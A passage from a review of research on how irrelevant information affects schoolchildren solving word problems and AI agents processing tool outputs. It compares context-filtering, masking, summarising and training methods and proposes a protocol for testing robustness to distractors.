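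The benefits of signaling are also harder to attribute to learners ignoring irrelevant content, because a heading can show how the parts of a lesson fit together even when every part matters. In the meta-analysis *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues, the better retention*, cues lowered learners' ratings of cognitive load by only 0.11 standard deviations.

Studies of word problems already measure the effect of removing irrelevant information, because they compare problems with and without it. Hickendorff's Dutch pupils, for example, would have scored three or four points higher without the extra number. Marking is less well studied. Children underlined the relevant information in the 1999 study by Passolunghi and colleagues, but the study didn't test whether this helped them.

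Pupils who do their own highlighting have to judge what is relevant, and they may be the people who find that hardest. Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues (2021), in *Five Strategies for Optimizing Instructional Materials*, reviewed lessons improved by instructors and lessons that learners improved themselves, for instance by underlining or summarising. The results were mixed, but the researchers suggest that novices may learn more when the instructor improves the lesson, and experts when they do it themselves.

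A teacher who crosses out the delivery charge in Nora's problem has already read the question, and so is very unlikely to be wrong about what matters. The gains from editing lessons and from notices both come from people in this position.

### Who judges relevance for an agent?

Developers have several ways to keep irrelevant tool output away from an agent. They differ in which person or program decides what is relevant and in how much information is available at that point.

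| Method | Who judges relevance | When | If the judgement is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering search results | A ranking program or a model | Before the agent reads the results | The agent misses a record, but can search again |
| Masking old outputs | Nobody, because the rule goes by age | After a fixed number of steps | The agent has to repeat the lookup |
| Summarising the history | A language model | When the context is nearly full, or at fixed intervals | The agent continues from an incomplete or false record |
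| Giving a subtask its own context | The model that does the subtask | When it reports back | The main agent never learns the omitted fact |
| Extracting fields with code | The model that writes the program | After the request, before the program runs | The program returns the wrong data, but the original remains |

### Filtering search results

A filter can work well when the right record is available. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a store of 623 histories in which an agent had completed a task using websites, business software or apps. They then wrote 2,391 new tasks based on the old ones, usually changing details such as names, files and dates. For each new task, a search program found five histories, and a language model chose one using short descriptions. The agent received notes based on that history.

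The agent completed 62.3% of the tasks when the model chose from the five search results, 56.1% when it was given the top result, and 44.8% when it was given one at random. Choosing perfectly would have added only 1.8 points to the model's score. The test was favourable, though, because 97.8% of the searches returned at least one usable history, whereas a search of a live database may return nothing relevant.

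A filter's output also depends on the query it is given. If Nora's agent has wrongly decided to look for rules on refunding delivery, a filter that ranks pages by their similarity to that search will keep the pages about delivery. Those pages are distractors, even though the filter has worked correctly. Comparing each page with Nora's original message would be safer.

Lee and colleagues tried three methods of *context engineering*, the practice of choosing and organising what goes into a model's context, and none noticeably improved performance on NoisyBench. The methods removed only some of the distractors and sometimes discarded information that the task needed. They also rely on language models, which distractors can mislead. However, these methods refine prompts, keep an external memory or build up a playbook of advice. They weren't designed to screen each tool output, so their failure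 is only weak evidence against filters.

### Masking old outputs

Masking requires no judgement. *The Complexity Trap* tested a version in which the agent saw its ten most recent tool outputs in full, while a short placeholder replaced each older one. The agent's reasoning and actions stayed in the context. A competing method used a language model to summarise the older steps, 21 at a time, and also left the last ten steps unchanged. The table gives the percentage of 500 software problems that each agent solved.

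| Model | Everything kept | Old outputs masked | Old steps summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |

Masking cut the cost per problem by 51% to 57% in four of the five cases. Success rates changed little in the first four rows, but both methods lowered the rate significantly in the last row, where summaries reduced it by nine points. *The Complexity Trap* concludes that the savings come without a significant loss of performance, which is true of most of these models but not all.

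Masking old tool outputs did not clearly raise these agents' success rates, as it should have if the outputs had badly distracted them. The old outputs may have done little harm, or the loss of useful facts may have roughly cancelled out the benefit of removing distractors. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because masking hides both distractors and useful facts.

The right number of outputs to keep also depends on the software that runs the agent. In a smaller test with a different agent program, OpenHands, a window of ten outputs made performance much worse, and the researchers had to enlarge it to 58 to match the results with summaries. They suggest that OpenHands needs a larger window because it keeps failed attempts in the history. A window based on age can also keep the wrong outputs, such as the old contents of a file the agent has since changed. In Nora's case,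 it could keep a recent page about damaged furniture and hide the returns policy that the agent read at the start.

### Summarising the history

A summary can preserve an old fact that masking would hide, but only if the model writing it identifies the fact as important. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this goes wrong in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had completed in all three runs, interrupted each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had a model shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary.

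The agent completed an average of 56.7% of the tasks across 12 summarising models. It did best with summaries written by Claude Opus 5, but still failed 31.5% of the tasks. The test was strict, since the agent could take only as many further steps as the original successful run had needed. Repeating a single lookup could make it run out of steps, and some runs would probably have failed even with the full history.

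How much a summary has to preserve depends on the kind of work. In search tasks, success fell from 52.9% after an early interruption to 34.6% after a late one, while in coding tasks it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A coding agent's progress remains in the files it has edited, whereas a search agent's findings may exist only in its context. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by having coding agents continue from the edited files with neither the history nor a summary. After an early interruption, these agents completed 66.7% of their tasks, compared with 64.0% with summaries, so the summaries had added nothing. After a late interruption, summaries did help, raising completion from 71.9% to 86.1%.

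Among failed runs, those in which a summary left out something critical were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Other summaries presented a guess as settled, and this error was more common in runs that ended too early than in runs that used up their steps. For example, if Nora's agent had only been considering whether to refund delivery, a summary might state that the shop owes her $24. To catch such errors, *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes tracing each entry in a summary to its source and removing reasoning that neither a tool output nor the agent's earlier memory supports.

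Summaries may also make it harder for an agent to recognise when to stop. In *The Complexity Trap*, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking, and the researchers suspect that summaries hide signs of failure. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested this more directly by sampling an agent's next action 24 times from the same point, with a summary, a truncated history or the full history. With a summary, the agent more often kept acting when it should have finished. The experiment doesn't establish whether the summary omitted or distorted the agent's progress, or whether the agent failed to use what the summary contained.

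Longer runs can also have a simpler cause, such as a configuration error. *T1* (2026) reports that during its agent's training, a mismatched length setting made 98.3% of attempts to summarise the full history fail. The agent continued with a short fragment of its history, repeated earlier work, and took an average of 30 turns instead of 22.

Better summarising models should reduce these errors, but they can't eliminate them. *KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument for this. Write C(H) for the summary of a history H. Because a summary discards information, there can be two different histories with the same summary:

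C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

Suppose Nora paid $6 for delivery of the bookcase in one history and $9 in the other, and both summaries mention only that she bought a bookcase. If she asks what she paid for delivery, an agent that has only the summary can't answer correctly in both cases. The summariser had no reason to keep the charge, because it was irrelevant until she asked. An agent that can look up the order again avoids the problem but needs an extra step.

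The timing of a summary therefore matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* points out that waiting until the context is almost full leaves outdated text in place for many steps. Summarising at fixed intervals can interrupt a subtask and erase facts the agent is still using. The end of a subtask is a more natural time to summarise, because the agent then knows which details it needed.

### Giving a subtask its own context

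An agent can hand part of its work to a *sub-agent*, a model that works in a separate context. *Slipstream* (2026) describes sub-agents as returning a shorter result. Nora's agent might use a sub-agent to find what she paid for the lamp she is returning. The sub-agent reads all three orders and returns only that order 1041 contains two lamps at $18 each, with no delivery charge, so the bookcase details stay out of the main agent's context.

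The sub-agent has a specific question before it starts reading, unlike a model that summarises a whole history, but it may have no other information about the task. In the earlier returned-tablet case, a sub-agent asked only for the price would probably leave out the payment method that decided the refund, and the main agent would have no sign that anything was missing. Neither *The Complexity Trap* nor *CompAct-Bench* compared separate contexts with the other methods, so their results don't show how often such omissions would happen.

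### Extracting fields with code

Many tools return their output as JSON, a format that nests labelled values and lists. A model can read the full output and answer directly, or it can write a short program that extracts the fields it needs and read only the result.

In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real outputs from services covering hotels, car hire, aeroplane seats, shoes and company filings. They found that the choice of processing method could change performance by 3% to 50%.

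Some models were much less accurate with larger tool outputs. When Kate and colleagues merged more records into an output, increasing it from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large. Adding records increases both the length and the number of similar facts, so this test doesn't show which caused the drop. But some errors looked like distraction by similar facts. For example, a model asked for the area of one type of hotel room gave the area of another.

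All 15 models did better with code when a question required selecting or combining several records, as in finding the total that Nora has spent. When a question asked for a single value, 10 of the 15 did better by reading the output directly. For example, when GPT-4o switched from direct answers to code, its answers changed from wrong to right on 40% of the questions that involved combining records and from right to wrong on 2%. On single-value questions, 1% changed from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong.

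A model that writes code to process the data still has to read some irrelevant data, because it needs to know what the data look like. The models wrote the most accurate programs when they could see the full output. A shortened version, with one example from each list, was less useful but better than a description of the structure alone, which might not show, for instance, that every price is text beginning with "USD". The shortened version is probably a good compromise for very long outputs, since the program can still search all the records.

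To estimate how much a perfect selection would help, Kate and colleagues used the programs that had produced the correct answers to cut each output to its relevant parts. This reduced the average length from 60,968 characters to 5,056 and raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. It also simplified the structure, which may account for part of the gain. A real agent couldn't match this selection, because it required knowing how to find the answer. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have less to gain.

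### Knowing the task before cutting

The experiment with reused histories gives the clearest evidence that cutting content works better when it is done for a particular task. Li and colleagues gave the agent the chosen history as either the full record, a general summary that a model wrote before seeing the new task, or notes that a model wrote for the new task. The summary and the notes had the same length limit.

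The agent completed 38.4% of the tasks with no history, 47.9% with the general summary, 51.6% with the full record and 62.3% with the notes. The table groups the tasks by the length of the old history and shows the gain over no history in percentage points.

| Actions in the old history | Full record | General summary | Notes for the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 18.4 | 14.2 | 21.9 |
| 11–20 | 14.1 | 11.3 | 20.4 |
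| 21–35 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| More than 35 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Full records lost most of their value as they got longer, while the notes still added 13.2 points in the last row. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may not be the cause, because the tasks with longer histories were also harder. Without any history, the agent completed 55.2% of the tasks in the first row but 18.9% of those in the last.

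One of the figures for the notes also seems wrong. Their overall gain was 23.9 points, which is larger than the gain in any row, and an average can't exceed all its parts. If the table leaves out histories of fewer than five actions, they could explain this. But the notes did best in every row, so the discrepancy probably doesn't affect the ranking.

Much of the trouble with full records came from details of the old task. When the new task differed greatly from the old one, agents with the full record reused an outdated value, such as a name or file path, in 46.9% of tasks, compared with 10.9% for agents with the notes. An outdated name is a particularly difficult distractor because it is the kind of value the agent needs. Besides leaving out such details, the notes listed the values the agent had to look up again and the checks it should make, so some of their benefit probably came from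 this advice.

### When a shorter context makes things worse

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, success fell faster with a shortened context than with the normal one as tasks got longer. This appears to show that shortening the context is a mistake, and the paper warns developers that cutting context to save money is likely to backfire.

The tasks in this comparison make the result less surprising. In one, the agent applied a series of edits to a string of letters, and every edit affected the answer. In another, it tracked several account balances and learned only at the end which one to report, so deleting any of them earlier would have been unsafe. A third task did contain distractors, but the reported decline combines all three tasks. Shortening the context preserved a record of the current state and a few recent steps, and mostly removed the agent's earlier work. The paper attributes the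 harm to this loss.

The comparison also used older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and left out the study's one task that required tools. Its "padded" condition gave the agent all the steps in a single prompt, so it didn't test the effect of irrelevant text.

Two of the other experiments cut text by similar amounts with opposite results. Kate and colleagues reduced tool outputs to about a twelfth of their length, and accuracy rose. Chen and colleagues had models reduce histories to a tenth, and the agent then failed 43% of tasks that it had previously completed every time. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is rough. Another difference is that Kate and colleagues knew exactly which fields each question needed, while the summarising models had to predict what the agent would need later.

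Deleting content is therefore safest once the request has made clear what is irrelevant. Before that, the agent needs a way to recover what was deleted. Li and colleagues recommend storing the complete records and giving the agent only a short account written for its current task. For Nora's refund, that account would contain the lamp order, and the bookcase order would stay in the database in case she asked about it next.

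## Does practice with distractors help?

Practice helps language models ignore the kinds of distractor they practised on, usually without lowering their scores on problems without distractors. There is much less evidence that it helps them ignore new kinds. Pupils also get better at word problems when they learn to recognise a problem's structure, but it is unclear how much of that gain comes from ignoring distractors.

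### Teaching pupils to recognise the problem

A *schema* is a pattern that many word problems share, such as a total made up of parts or a comparison of two amounts. Schema instruction teaches pupils to recognise the pattern and fit a problem's numbers into it, which should make irrelevant numbers easier to spot. For example, a pupil who knows that a refund is the price of an item times the number returned can see that Nora's $6 delivery charge isn't part of the calculation.

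Fuchs and colleagues developed a version called schema-broadening instruction, which also prepares pupils for problems that look unfamiliar. In *Explicitly teaching for transfer* (2003), teachers prompted pupils to look in new problems for broad categories that share a solution method. The Institute of Education Sciences, a US government research agency, describes tutoring of this kind in which pupils also learned to transfer relevant and irrelevant information into graphs, charts and pictures.

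Jitendra, Dupuis and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Impact of Schema-Based Instruction*, tested schema instruction on 109 third graders with mathematics difficulties. The schema and control pupils both got extra lessons in groups of two to four for 12 weeks, so extra attention alone can't explain a difference in their scores. The schema group then scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a word-problem test, which puts its average pupil at about the 68th percentile of the control group.

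The result fits the idea that pupils use irrelevant numbers because they can't tell which ones matter. But schema instruction also helps pupils choose the right operation, so it could raise scores even on a test with no irrelevant numbers.

### More irrelevant sentences in each lesson

Swanson (2015), in *Cognitive strategy interventions improve word problem solving and working memory in children*, gave pupils much more practice with irrelevant information. The study included 204 third graders in southern California, about half of them with mathematics difficulties. Three of the four groups had 20 half-hour lessons over eight weeks. The problems these pupils solved on their own contained one irrelevant sentence in the early lessons and five in the last.

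One group learned six verbal steps, which included underlining the question and crossing out information they didn't need. Another learned the same steps and also put the numbers into diagrams, while a third used only the diagrams. The fourth group had only ordinary school lessons.

The table shows average scores on a standard test of story problems after the training, measured in standard deviations of the scores before training. Swanson adjusted the scores for earlier performance and reading.

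| Pupils | Verbal steps | Steps and diagrams | Diagrams | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Difficulties, lower working memory | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Difficulties, higher working memory | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| No difficulties, lower working memory | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| No difficulties, higher working memory | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

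All three trained groups practised with the same growing number of irrelevant sentences, but only the group that learned the verbal steps alone clearly did better overall than the untrained group. Practice with distractors therefore wasn't enough by itself. Crossing out unneeded information doesn't clearly explain the gain, because the group that combined the steps with diagrams also learned to do this but did no better than the untrained group.

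None of the training made a significant difference for pupils with both mathematics difficulties and lower working memory, who most needed help. Training may have lowered the scores of some pupils with lower working memory but no mathematics difficulties. In that subgroup, those who learned both steps and diagrams scored about half a standard deviation below the untrained group. Each of these subgroups had only about 13 children, so the figures are very uncertain.

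The test gave one score for story problems in general, so it can't show whether trained pupils lost less accuracy when a problem contained an irrelevant number, or whether they had started crossing out numbers they needed. A better test would give every pupil matched problems with and without distractors and count how often they used irrelevant numbers and how often they left out necessary ones. It could also measure separately how well pupils identify relevant information, as *Effects of Intervention on Word-Problem Language Features of Grade 3 Students* did with 145 third graders.

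### Training pupils to hold back

Training in inhibition is based on a different explanation of why people make mistakes. Houdé and Borst (2014) argue in *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* that people often know a correct method but fail to block a shortcut that usually works. For example, young children say that a spread-out row of objects contains more than a shorter row with the same number, although even younger children show some understanding of number. On this account, they need to learn to block the rule that longer means more. Using every number in a word problem could be a similar shortcut.

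A program called Stop & Think applies this idea to school lessons. *Domain-Specific Inhibitory Control Training*, by Wilkinson, Smid and colleagues (2019), covers such training for counterintuitive ideas in mathematics and science. *How Do Executive Functions Influence Children’s Reasoning About Counterintuitive Concepts* describes the program as a computer game show whose host reminds children to stop and think before they answer. Three contestants then explain their reasoning, and the game reveals which one is right. The other two are wrong, one because of a common misconception and one in some other way.

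If children improve with this program, the reason might be that they hear the correct reasoning, rather than that their inhibition gets better. Pausing gives a child time to reconsider Nora's delivery charge, while hearing the reasoning teaches the child that the charge belongs to another purchase. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group only the reminders and another only the explanations.

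Swanson's trial offers some indirect evidence. Swanson expected practice with more and more irrelevant sentences to improve children's control of attention, and measured this with two working memory tests. On the visual test, the group with both steps and diagrams scored 0.63, compared with −0.21 for untrained pupils, but the two groups did equally well on word problems. The group that did best on word problems scored only 0.12 on the visual test. Better working memory doesn't seem to explain the gain in problem solving. This fits Ng's finding that neither working memory nor inhibition, which is a different ability, predicted how much accuracy pupils lost to irrelevant numbers.

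Schema instruction has the stronger case for now, because it teaches pupils what belongs in a problem. Some lessons teach this more directly. The Institute of Education Sciences describes another trial in which a tutor read each problem aloud and asked pupils which information they needed and which they didn't.

### Training models on examples

In the first experiments of this kind on language models, Shi and colleagues changed the prompt instead of training the models. They added an irrelevant sentence to the worked example and included a solution that ignored it. The models then did better on GSM-IC, but this only showed that they could follow an example while it was in the prompt.

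*Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts the model itself to reproduce the answers in a set of training examples. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes how to add distractors to such a set. For each example, the researchers create versions with one to three extra instructions and up to three pieces of irrelevant data. These additions are irrelevant because they don't change the correct output, so the model is trained to give the same answer with or without them.

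However, the input also contains a block that states which instruction and data to use, so a model can succeed by following that block without learning to judge relevance. This approach is useful when a program can supply the block, but an agent that has just received three of Nora's orders has to work out which one matters.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Lee and colleagues built a training set called NoisyInstruct, in which a question may come alone, with a helpful hint, with a distractor or with both. They trained models to produce the answer together with the information that supports it. On NoisyBench with random documents, this lowered Qwen3-4B's average score from 35.7 to 21.2. They attribute the drop to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new ones. That is plausible, and the fine-tuned models' scores in the clean condition would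 help test it, because forgetting should lower those too.

### Rewarding the answer or the evidence

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task several times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. A common method compares each score r with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at Nora's refund are correct and earn 1 point each, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58.

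The method needs some correct attempts, and distracted models may be able to supply them. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that every model tested gave the correct response a higher average probability per token than the response that followed a distracting instruction. Those distractors were instructions, so the same may not hold for irrelevant facts.

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it by luck or from memory, even if its reasoning was full of irrelevant details. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second reward, called RARE (rationale-aware reward). To earn it, the model has to quote or paraphrase the useful information in a marked part of its reasoning, which another model checks against a reference. In Nora's case, the agent would earn this reward for picking out order 1041.

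The table gives the average NoisyBench scores of two models after each kind of training.

| Model | Distractor | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chats | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negative | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
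| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chats | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negative | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The paper prints 55.5 in the first row, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores behind it is 44.6. Most of RARE's lead in that row after this correction comes from a single logic test, on which the model scored 33.4 with RARE and 15.9 with the outcome reward alone. If both scores had been 15.9, RARE would have led by 1.2 points instead of 6.5.

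The smaller model's results have a bigger problem. In the paper's main results, the untrained Qwen3-4B scores 45.2 with random documents, 46.5 with random chats and 32.7 with hard negatives. Compared with those figures, the model trained with RARE barely improved, and it did worse with random chats. The settings may have differed between the two experiments, but it is hard to say how much this model gained from training. The comparison between kinds of reward is safer, assuming its scores all came from the same set-up.

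RARE did little for the larger model on agent tasks. With hard negatives, its success rate fell from 21.9% to 21.3% in the simulated shop and from 38.7% to 38.3% on the airline tasks. The smaller model's success rate in the shop rose from 13.0% to 22.4%, but it rose to 23.1% with the outcome reward alone. Rewarding agents for identifying useful content is a sensible idea, but there is only weak evidence that it helps them.

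Lee and colleagues took the training and test distractors from different sources and found little similarity between the two sets. Most test distractors were much longer than the training prompts, which had at most 4,096 tokens during reinforcement learning. But both sets contained the same three kinds of distractor, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would handle a kind they hadn't trained on.

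The researchers also report that training with RARE raised scores in the clean condition, perhaps because the training set included clean examples. This suggests that the models had not begun to discard information they needed, but it isn't conclusive, because a habit of discarding unlikely-looking records might do the most harm when there are many records to choose from.

### Drawing the quantities first

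*DAGGER* has a model write down how the quantities in a problem depend on one another before anything is calculated. The model marks each quantity as needed or as a distractor, and an ordinary program does the arithmetic. For Nora's problem, the result might look like this:

| Quantity | Value | Distractor? | Used to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a lamp | 18 | No | Refund |
| Lamps returned | 1 | No | Refund |
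| Lamps bought | 2 | Yes | Nothing |
| Delivery charge | 6 | Yes | Nothing |
| Refund | Price × lamps returned | No | Final answer |

The program starts from the refund and works backwards through the quantities that determine it. It never reaches the delivery charge, because the charge doesn't affect the refund.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on 3,000 problems with graphs that GPT-4.1 had written, keeping only graphs that produced the right answer. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on another 3,000 problems. Each graph received half a point for a valid format, half a point for running without errors and one point for the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 12-billion-parameter model answered correctly in one of the two Bangla sets.

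| Method | Clean | With distractors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 72.3 | 48.7 | 23.6 |
| Graph, no training | 74.2 | 61.1 | 13.1 |
| Graph, after training | 78.8 | 66.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the improvement in robustness came from the graph format. Training raised accuracy on clean problems and problems with distractors by similar amounts, so the drop in accuracy caused by distractors barely changed. On the other set of problems, the drop was 22.5 points with ordinary reasoning, 12.7 with graphs but no training, and 14.4 with both graphs and training.

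Marking the distractors also helped. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on graphs without the marks, its accuracy on problems with distractors was 60.4%, compared with 65.4% with the marks. On clean problems, accuracy was only 0.6 points higher with the marks. So if labelling irrelevant quantities made the model discard needed ones, it did not happen often enough to lower its score.

*DAGGER* is also the best evidence here that a method can work on unfamiliar distractors. The researchers added no distractors to the training problems, which already contained an average of 0.21 each, compared with 2.7 in the test problems. The trained model was nearly as accurate overall as a small reasoning model (69.4% against 71.4%) and used about a ninth of the tokens. The method worked less well for a smaller Gemma model, which still lost 23 to 27 points of accuracy to distractors after training.

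Like a situation model, the graph represents relations before the solver calculates. But it mainly records quantities and operations, not who bought something and when. This may be why distractors about the same kind of object with a different owner remained the hardest. The researchers suggest that ruling these out may require a richer representation.

Such graphs would be hard to use for many agent tasks. An arithmetic problem has a fixed set of quantities, while a shop agent, for example, may not know what information it needs until it has read the returns policy. The agent could still list the fields that each action depends on before it acts, but *DAGGER* doesn't test this.

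### Practice in noisy environments

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simulated environments where users could be unclear, change their minds or give irrelevant information. The tools were also unreliable, with much the same faults as in AgentNoiseBench. The researchers did not measure the effect of redundant results separately.

The agent attempted each task 64 times. At first, none of the attempts contained noise, and the researchers then added noise in stages to up to half of them. They made the noise more frequent and more difficult whenever the gap in success rate between clean and noisy attempts fell below 5 percentage points, which kept the practice challenging without overwhelming the agent.

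They also calculated advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose 90% of clean attempts and 30% of noisy ones succeed, with equal numbers of each. A noisy success would have an advantage of 0.82 in one combined group, but 1.53 when compared only with other noisy attempts. Separate groups therefore give the agent more credit for succeeding despite the noise.

The table compares this training with the same reinforcement learning method without noise. It shows average success rates in the simulated shop, in percent.

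| Model | Training | Clean | Noisy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 35.3 | 24.1 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean only | 46.5 | 31.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean and noisy | 47.6 | 36.4 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 49.1 | 31.1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean only | 58.6 | 37.7 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean and noisy | 60.3 | 43.2 | 17.1 |

Training without noise made both models better overall but widened the gap between clean and noisy conditions. Adding noise to the training brought the gap back to about where it started, with higher success than before training. It also raised clean scores slightly in all six areas tested, so there is no sign that the agents became too likely to disregard ordinary tool outputs.

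Training worked best when it mixed clean and noisy attempts. In food-delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 21.5% of noisy tasks after the full training, 16.0% after training without noise, and 13.3% when every practice attempt was noisy. With noise in every attempt, its success on clean tasks was also only 14.8%, barely above the untrained model's 13.8%, so too much noise seems to have stopped the agent from learning the task itself.

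After training, Qwen3-8B's average number of tool calls in the noisy shop also fell from 13.9 to 11.4. This reduction could be useful, since irrelevant records led other agents to make extra lookups in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. But the length of its responses, not counting its reasoning, roughly doubled in both clean and noisy conditions. The agent therefore used more tokens in the clean condition, even though its success there didn't fall.

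The noisy test came from AgentNoiseBench itself, so the results show that practice carries over to new tasks but give little evidence about whether it carries over to new kinds of noise.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, tested how far such practice carries over to other work, but used failed and corrupted tool responses, not irrelevant ones. They trained Qwen3-4B on shop tasks with extra notes on how to recover from failures, then tested it without the notes. On new shop tasks with tool failures, it succeeded 26.4% of the time, compared with 20.1% for the untrained model, and its score without tool failures stayed at about 64%. The gain was only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a separate test of tool use. If practice with irrelevant records is similarly specific, an agent that has learned to ignore Nora's bookcase may need new practice to ignore extra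 details in an airline booking.

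## How should robustness to irrelevant content be tested?

A fair test gives an agent the same tasks with and without irrelevant records in its tool outputs, and changes nothing else. It also includes tasks in which an odd-looking record is relevant, because otherwise an agent could do well by ignoring anything unusual. No benchmark covered here does all of this, but researchers have tried most of the parts separately. The protocol below combines them.

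### Step 1: Check that the distractors are irrelevant

People who write distractors are poor judges of whether the distractors are irrelevant, because they already have an answer in mind. For example, a researcher might add a note that Nora belongs to the shop's loyalty scheme. If the returns policy gives members an extra credit on every return, the note changes the correct action, and the test would penalise an agent for carefully following the policy.

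At least two people who didn't write the distractors should read the request, the shop's rules and the tool outputs. They should decide whether the added record could change the correct action at any point in the task, whether it supports or contradicts the answer, and whether it contains an instruction.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar check on SafeActBench, but their annotators judged which evidence each action needed, not whether distractors were irrelevant. For 120 cases, two annotators worked out the evidence requirements before seeing the official ones, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed on whether the evidence supported the action in 96% of cases.

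High agreement can be misleading when most distractors are fine. Two checkers who each approved 95% of distractors at random would still agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.87 for the judgement about supporting evidence, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers can also slip in a few records that do change the answer, such as a note that the shop has already refunded the lamp, to see whether the checkers catch them.

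Checking the added text also keeps other problems out of the test. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang and colleagues used four types of added text as distractors. Only background on the topic and facts about similar people or things are clearly irrelevant. A third type paraphrased the needed evidence, and the fourth added words such as "reportedly", which could reasonably make a reader less certain.

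### Step 2: Change only what the tool returns

The clean condition shows whether the agent can do the task. In the other condition, the distractors should arrive in the tool output, as they would in real use, rather than in the prompt, where NoisyBench put them. The way text reaches an agent can affect accuracy even when the underlying facts are the same. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using a chemistry simulator whose reports were up to 846,800 characters long. The researchers either pasted the report into the tool result or gave the agent a table of contents from which it could open parts of the report. The agents calculated the right value about as often with either method, but chose it as their answer less often with the table of contents. When the researchers continued the same simulation with both methods, GPT-5.2 scored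 9.4 points lower with the table of contents.

Researchers can add distractors with a small program that sits between the agent and the tool and inserts the same extra records whenever the agent makes a particular lookup. Any later lookups must be consistent with those records. If Nora's account lists a bookcase, opening that order should show a bookcase. If it returned an error, the test would measure how the agent handles broken tools.

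The *harness*, the software that runs the model as an agent, must also stay the same. On 570 SafeActBench cases, GLM-5.2's success rate was 6.8 points lower with one harness than with another. Where possible, a program should score the results, for example by reading the refund from the shop's database, because irrelevant records could also distract a language model acting as judge.

Both conditions must also give the model the same help in finding the question. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* repeats the target question at the end of the prompt and instructs the model to answer only that one. This makes the model less likely to answer a distractor question, but it also makes the test easier than ordinary agent work, where the request usually comes before the tool outputs.

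### Step 3: Vary one feature at a time

Distractors differ in kind, amount, position within a tool output, and the step at which the agent reads them. If researchers change several of these together, they can't tell which one matters.

Even "similar to the needed record" covers several features. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 records, only one of which answered the question. They padded the records so that every condition had about 20,000 tokens, and balanced the position of the needed record across the beginning, middle and end. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models from 2025, with an equivalent for Nora's lamp.

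| Other records | Equivalent for Nora's lamp | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Weather reports | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Same subject, different property | Weights of lamps | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Same format, different person or thing | Other customers' orders | 88.9 | 96.7 |
| Similar name | Orders from people with Nora's surname | 100.0 | 98.3 |

Records in the same format did the most harm, while similar names did little or none. Only Claude's drop of 11.1 points was statistically significant (95% interval: 2.8 to 22.2 points). But a benchmark that combined these kinds of records into one "hard" condition would have missed the difference between them.

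A simple calculation shows why kind and amount need separate tests. Suppose an agent ignores each distractor with probability q, independently of the others. It then ignores all N of them with probability

q^N.

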